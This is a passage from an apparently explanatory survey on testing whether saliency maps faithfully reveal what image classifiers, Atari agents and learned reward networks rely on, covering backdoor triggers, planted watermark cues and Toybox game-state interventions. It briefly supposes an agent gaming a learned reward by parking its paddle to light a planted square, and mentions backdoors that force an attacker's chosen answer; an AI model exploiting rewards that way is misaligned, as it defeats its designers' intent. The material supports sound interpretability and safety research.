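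All four methods did much better with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. Images with the trigger had the higher $A$ at least 94% of the time. No method detected the networks trained with one class of images missing or with faces blurred. Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so they regard failures as stronger evidence than passes. However, their measure compares whole maps automatically, and a person might notice a small bright corner that barely affects the average distance.

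Grad-CAM did far better in a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), where a white square in the corner marked pictures of cars. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the corner in 100% of images with the square and 92% of images without it. For the plain gradient, the figures were 96% and 56%. A method's success with one corner cue is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with another.

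### A marked cue that the network doesn't use

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found false alarms again in a larger experiment. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three sets of photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. They ranked a dog above a cat 92% of the time when the watermark was as informative as in training, but only 79% when it was equally common on both animals.

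All five map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever set the network had trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. A bright watermark on one of these maps was therefore almost no evidence of whether the network relied on it.

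Some of this marking may be faithful. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may have to detect them to ignore them, and the networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when shown one.

The hint-pixel maps did not have this problem, perhaps because a blur map measures a change in the network's output. Several of the methods that Clark and colleagues tested instead give more importance to pixels with large numerical values. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had small values, three of the five methods generally gave the watermark less importance. They didn't test occlusion maps, so their result may not apply to the maps of Atari reward networks.

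### Cues with no place of their own

The shape of a cue also matters. Suppose a frame has 84 by 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and compare two reward networks:

$$R_{\text{corner}} = x_1, \qquad R_{\text{tint}} = \frac{1}{7056}\sum_{i=1}^{7056} x_i$$

The reward $R_{\text{corner}}$ depends on a single corner pixel, and the reward $R_{\text{tint}}$ depends on the average brightness of the screen. Each cue can move its reward from 0 to 1. The gradient of $R_{\text{corner}}$ is 1 at the corner and 0 elsewhere, so its saliency map shows a bright spot. The gradient of $R_{\text{tint}}$ is about 0.00014 everywhere, so its map is an even grey. Covering a 3 by 3 square changes $R_{\text{tint}}$ by at most 0.0013, and blurring hardly changes it because the overall brightness stays nearly the same.

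If we add 0.1 times the value of one pixel on the ball to $R_{\text{tint}}$, a full change in brightness moves the reward ten times as much as that pixel does. But the pixel's gradient is about 700 times that of any other pixel, so the map seems to show a network that relies on the ball.

Zhou and colleagues tested several cues of this kind, including a blurred edge, a dimmed centre and a shifted colour. The best of their five methods assigned 69% of its total importance to the altered region, which on average covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40% and an ideal one close to 100%. The maps also tended to mark the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though the absence was just as informative.

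A cue that overlaps the relevant object is also hard to detect. In the experiment with coloured cubes, a map would mark the cube whether the reward network used its size or its colour. A moving cue is hard to detect when maps are pooled over many images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling assumes the shortcut stays in one place.

The Seaquest score display was an easy case because it is small, stays in the same place and appears in every frame. In Enduro, a harder case, the scenery changes with snow, fog and nightfall as the race goes on. A reward network could therefore use overall brightness to estimate elapsed time, and a saliency map would probably not reveal this.

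### Building the test for a reward network

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their map method on a network with a known shortcut before using it on the real one. For a reward network in Breakout, the test could work as follows.

1. Cover the score and add a 3 by 3 square in a corner that lights up whenever the player earns a point.
2. Train several reward networks on these frames, and several controls on frames where the square lights up equally often but at random.
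3. Switch the square on and off in new frames without changing anything else. The predicted reward should change by nearly 1 in the cue networks and hardly at all in the controls.
4. Make maps for both groups and divide the average score around the square by the average over the whole frame. The result should be high only for the cue networks.
5. Repeat the test with harder cues, such as a slightly brighter screen or a ball that changes shade.

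The ball and bricks may predict the point as well as the square does, so the experimenter should include frames where the square is lit but nobody has scored. An occlusion map can't mark the square when it is dark, just as it can't mark the missing goal in the gridworld, but a gradient map might.

The experimenter could shuffle the rewards among the transitions before adding the square, so that only the square predicts the reward. The correct explanation is then certain, but the network learns nothing about Breakout, so the shuffled and unshuffled versions are both useful. With preference training, the square would light up on the same scoring steps, and the clip with more points would contain more lit frames.

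People who don't know about the square should also inspect a mix of cue networks and controls. Counting how many of each they reject would measure both missed faults and false alarms.

The last stage is to train policies. If the square lights up at random, it acts much like a constant bonus and does no harm when all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can light the square by keeping its paddle at the left edge, it has a strong incentive to do so. The saliency map could be the same in both cases.

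As of December 2026, there is no known planted-cue test of saliency maps on a reward network with image input. Researchers have studied spurious cues in learned rewards, but without testing whether saliency maps reveal them. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) showed that when a network learns a reward by distinguishing an agent from an expert, it relies on irrelevant features, which makes the agent perform worse.

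The gridworlds of Chen and colleagues would be a convenient place to start because they already contain different kinds of planted cue. In one task the goal is usually in the same place during training, and in another the agent must pick up a key that is usually yellow. One could train reward networks on these tasks and test whether saliency maps can reveal a preference for a location, and whether they fail, as one would expect, when the cue is the key's colour.

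## Changing the game itself: tests on Breakout and Amidar agents

Researchers can change the game that a trained agent plays and check whether an explanation drawn from its saliency map still holds. Planting a cue, by contrast, changes what the network learns. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the game for agents trained on Breakout and Amidar, two Atari games. They concluded that a saliency map is an exploratory tool, which can suggest explanations of an agent but not establish them. Saulières still refers readers to their work for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in reinforcement learning.

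### Forty explanations, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of these papers used a map as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence.

In one paper, researchers put an extra pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's usual path, and the agent ignored it. They also turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before. In a second paper, researchers ran more games of Seaquest and found that the submarine mostly died of suffocation, which supported their claim that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen.

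Many of the other explanations would have been easy to test. For example, researchers could change the colours of the sky and mountains in Enduro to test the claim that an agent recognises dawn from them and gets ready for the next race. Others were too vague to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

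Seventeen of the 46 claims come from one paper, so the percentages partly reflect one group's habits. Counting by paper gives a slightly better picture, since two of the 11 papers include further evidence.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

$$\{X\}\text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned }\{R\}\text{, resulting in }\{B\}$$

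Here $X$ is a set of things on the screen, $R$ is what the agent has learned to represent, and $B$ is its behaviour. The first example is about tunnels in Breakout, which are gaps through the wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a tunnel bounces around behind the wall and clears many bricks quickly. The claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball towards it. A saliency map can support only the first part of this claim, that the bricks are salient.

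To test the rest, the experimenter changes $X$, preferably in the game state, which is the game's internal record of where everything is. If the experimenter moves the ball there, the game draws an ordinary frame with the ball in a new place. Blurring or covering pixels changes the picture but not the game state, and usually produces a picture that the game could never draw.

A change to the game state can still alter more than intended. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the meaning of interest, such as mirroring a symmetrical board, from "fat-hand" changes that accidentally alter it, such as moving the player to a new position.

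They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets a researcher pause a game, edit its state and resume. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, describe versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They had no access to the original source code, so the copies are not exact, but agents trained with three standard algorithms scored about as well on them as on the originals. (Space Invaders was an exception, since Toybox has only its first level.)

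Editing the state also requires knowing the game's rules. In Amidar, enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy that the experimenter moves will jump back to its scheduled position at the next step unless the experimenter also changes the movement rule.

Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, a standard algorithm that produces both action scores and a value estimate. They made gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. For the object maps, they covered one whole object at a time with the background colour. They measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

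### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The original Breakout saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the bricks. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, changed the pattern too.

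They concluded that saliency depended on where the tunnel was, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general. The evidence appears to come from variations on one frame. They measured only saliency, so the test doesn't show where the agent would have hit the ball.

Tosch and colleagues did test the behaviour, with an agent trained by PPO instead of A2C. They removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long the agent took to clear it, repeating this for every brick in the wall. An agent that aims at tunnels should show some symmetry between left and right. This one cleared a central column very quickly and the column to its left a bit more slowly, while most other bricks took about the same time. It seemed to send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

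### Should the map have stayed the same?

Atrey and colleagues expected similar maps because a learned policy "should be semantically invariant" when the game changes in ways that don't matter. It is reasonable to expect this of a good player, but a network may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, and a faithful map has to reflect that difference.

A mirror image makes this precise. Let $V$ be the agent's value estimate and let $T$ be the operation that mirrors a frame $x$. If the network gives every frame the same value as its mirror image, the chain rule links their gradients:

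$$V(Tx)=V(x)\text{ for all }x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla V(Tx)=T\,\nabla V(x)$$

The gradient map of the mirrored frame is then the mirror image of the original map. The same is true of an occlusion map with a symmetrical patch, because covering a spot and then mirroring the frame gives the same picture as mirroring the frame and then covering the mirrored spot. If the map changes in any other way, the network does not treat the two frames alike. The change in the map is then correct, and it refutes the belief that the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are.

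Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) apply the same principle more generally in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They argue that if a network's predictions are invariant under some symmetry, a faithful explanation must agree with that symmetry. The argument does not apply to networks that lack the symmetry.

Atari networks have no built-in symmetry of this kind. Their convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, but a later layer usually has separate weights for each location. Even convolutional layers alone can use position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) demonstrates this with a one-layer network that learned to identify a patch's location in an image perfectly, using the effects of the image's edges.

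There is also direct evidence that Atari agents respond badly to changes that shouldn't matter. In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of line segments and earns a reward the first time it crosses each one, while avoiding five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled in one segment before the game began. This brought the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. When they filled in several segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing any segments.

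Another problem with shifting only the bricks in Breakout is that it changes the distance between the ball and the tunnel. Even a perfect player might then need a different shot, so its saliency map could change too. The full mirror image avoids this problem and is the strongest of the Breakout tests.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, since the game runs the same way every time. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board and therefore follows similar paths in each game.

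They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. They then measured how much the reward and the saliency of the score each differed from the original run. The table gives the correlations between these two differences.

| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
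| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the original run. The strongest correlation for object maps was 0.274, which accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

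Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four object-map correlations is statistically significant, but their appendix lists very small p-values for three of them. This discrepancy matters little, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations, and successive steps of a game are not independent. Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero and froze the reward whenever an agent died, which alone could create some correlation.

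Scrambling the score hurt the agent's performance, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important, but the explanation of how the agent used it was less well supported. Atrey and colleagues identify the two scrambled scores, the resets and the random numbers, as the ones that degraded performance. If the agent were looking up its moves by score, a fixed score should have been at least as harmful, because the agent would look up the same move at every step. This counts against a simple lookup table but doesn't rule it out, because the fixed and falling scores also affected the reward.

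Even a perfectly faithful map could give the same results as these maps. Suppose an agent uses the score as a lookup table, with the invented action values below. The last column is the blur score, which is half the sum of the squared changes in the action values when the score display is blurred.

| Display | Value of left | Value of right | Action | Saliency of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
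| 40 | 1 | −1 | Left | 1 |
| 60 | −1 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Blurred | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Replacing 40 with 60 makes the agent turn the wrong way, perhaps into an enemy, while the saliency of the score stays at 1. The map correctly shows that the score affects the action, but it cannot show which score leads to which action. Atrey and colleagues similarly say that saliency underdetermines the agent's behaviour. The Seaquest reward map had the same limitation.

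### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third test examined whether enemies were more salient when they were close to the player, as they seemed to be in the maps. This would fit an agent that had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation in the table means that closer enemies were more salient.

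| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, observed | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(For enemy 2, the published table has −0.298 in the first column. With 1,000 frames, the p-value of 0.35 beside it fits only −0.030, so the printed figure is almost certainly a misprint.)

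For object maps, saliency was almost unrelated to distance, except for enemy 4. The first error was therefore in the impression people got from watching the maps, before they inferred anything about the agent.

Atrey and colleagues also describe the blur maps as showing no correlation, which is a little too strong. All five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer, although distance accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation. The relation mostly disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves, so something else probably caused it. It may have been the stage of the game, since Tosch and colleagues note that the enemies close in as play goes on. But the tests with moved enemies used fewer frames, about 400 for enemy 1 and only about 100 for enemy 2 judging by the p-values, so they could easily have missed a weak effect.

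In the table of results for moved enemies, every value for gradient maps is exactly zero, including the p-values. This looks more like a failed calculation than a finding of no effect.

A weak relation with distance need not mean that the maps were wrong. Tosch and colleagues found that Amidar agents may have memorised enemies' paths more than they learned to avoid enemies. When they removed the jump button and started the enemies close to the player, their agent died quickly unless the enemies moved on the same schedule as in training. An agent that relies on memorised paths has little use for an enemy's current distance, so a faithful map of that agent should show at most a weak relation. Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of danger in a game where everything moves along tracks.

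### Turning maps into measurements

One reply to Atrey and colleagues is that the problem lies in inventing explanations from a few maps, and that researchers should measure many maps instead. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur maps of agents for six Atari games with a model of where expert human players look. Agents trained from different random seeds had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. During training, the correlation between agent and human maps rose from 0.170 to 0.320, and across stages of training it correlated strongly with the game score (0.813 on average).

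This is a correlation between two things that both change during training. Guo and colleagues did not alter what an agent's map marked to see whether the score changed, so their result doesn't show that looking where humans look makes an agent play better.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Beylier, Selder and colleagues posted in 2025, goes further by pairing its measurements with experiments. They cite the survey's figure that only 7% of claims had experimental support. Their method produces an attention profile, which gives each object in the game a share of the total saliency:

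$$h(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

The first sum is over $N=50$ game inputs $x$. The second is over the units $k$ in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the relevance to the output. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_o$ is the relevance of the pixels of object $o$ to that unit. Both are calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and are recalculated throughout training.

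The Breakout experiment compared four training algorithms, with ten agents each. Before their performance improved much, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle. They later diverged. DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO ended with about 20%.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks altered about as many pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence that the profile picked out something the agents used, because the profile distinguished the agents that would fail from those that wouldn't, and the harmful change from the harmless one.

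The experiment tests whether the bricks' appearance has a causal effect on the agents, but not why the agents needed it. The four algorithms also differ in many ways besides attention. To narrow this down, Beylier and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past transitions that DQN trains on repeatedly. With larger buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more fragile when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Because the buffer can change everything an agent learns, this result shows that attention and fragility are linked, but not that one causes the other.

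The other experiments are less direct. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly played the ball that received more of their attention. When a second ball earned no reward, agents still gave it some attention and sometimes played it. The rewards shaped both the attention and the choice of ball, so the match between them is useful for diagnosis but does not show whether one caused the other.

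In another task, a simulated arm pressed coloured buttons. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the buttons' positions instead of looking at them. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to them but scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. A better test would have moved the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and measured how often they missed.

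The map method is a further concern because, for the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues used a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues found this kind of rule insensitive to a network's later layers. Beylier and colleagues reassuringly repeated the main results with gradients and blurs, but those versions measured changes in the last hidden layer and left out the output layer. Their agreement is therefore little evidence as to whether the agent's choices depend on what the map marks. Doubling the size of the ball also raised its share of attention before any training, so each profile partly reflects object size.

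Combining data can hide a relation as well as create a false one. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated driving agents whose networks contain explicit attention weights. The correlation between collision risk and attention to other road users was only 0.088 across all time steps pooled, but it averaged 0.291 when calculated separately within each of the 31 drives where risk varied most.

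The researchers also compared three agents trained on different rewards. Attention to the planned route was 7.1% with no reward for following it, 33.5% when the reward included route-following, and 16.4% when it also included terms for safety and comfort. The 7.1% figure comes from only three drives. The researchers deliberately left aside whether attention explains the agents' decisions, and they did not test whether altering the route changed how the agents drove.

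### Which objections apply to reward networks

The objection to unnatural pixel changes applies fully to saliency maps of reward networks. So does the objection to after-the-fact explanations, since even Michaud and colleagues had to revise their first guess about the gridworld reward.

Long-term planning complicates saliency maps of agents but is less of a problem for those of reward networks. Guo and colleagues showed its effect by training agents with different discount factors. The Breakout map was brightest on the ball at a discount factor of 0.9 and on the number of lives left at 0.9999. On a reward network's map, a bright lives counter would be a reason for suspicion rather than a sign of planning.

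The template also becomes shorter, because a reward network outputs a reward instead of choosing actions. In the Amidar score test, each altered score could change the agent's next move and therefore every later frame, and early deaths cut the measurements short. With a reward network, the experimenter edits a frame, runs the network once and reads the new reward.

It is also easier to decide what should stay the same for a reward network. It is hard to say whether a good Breakout player should respond identically to every tunnel, but under the reward that Michaud and colleagues used, breaking a brick earns 1 on either side of the screen. An experimenter could mirror a stack of frames in which the ball breaks a brick, leaving the score display alone, and compare the network's two predictions. If the network outputs 0.95 for the original and 0.30 for the mirror image, the experimenter has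 found a fault without using a saliency map.

More games are now available for such tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, which has more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. HackAtari creates the variations by editing the console's memory, so the game still draws its own frames. Most variations make the game simpler, and a human player should do at least as well as before.

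The fixed and random scores from the Amidar test would also be useful for testing a reward network trained with the score visible, because they would extend the score edits proposed for Seaquest from single inputs to whole games.
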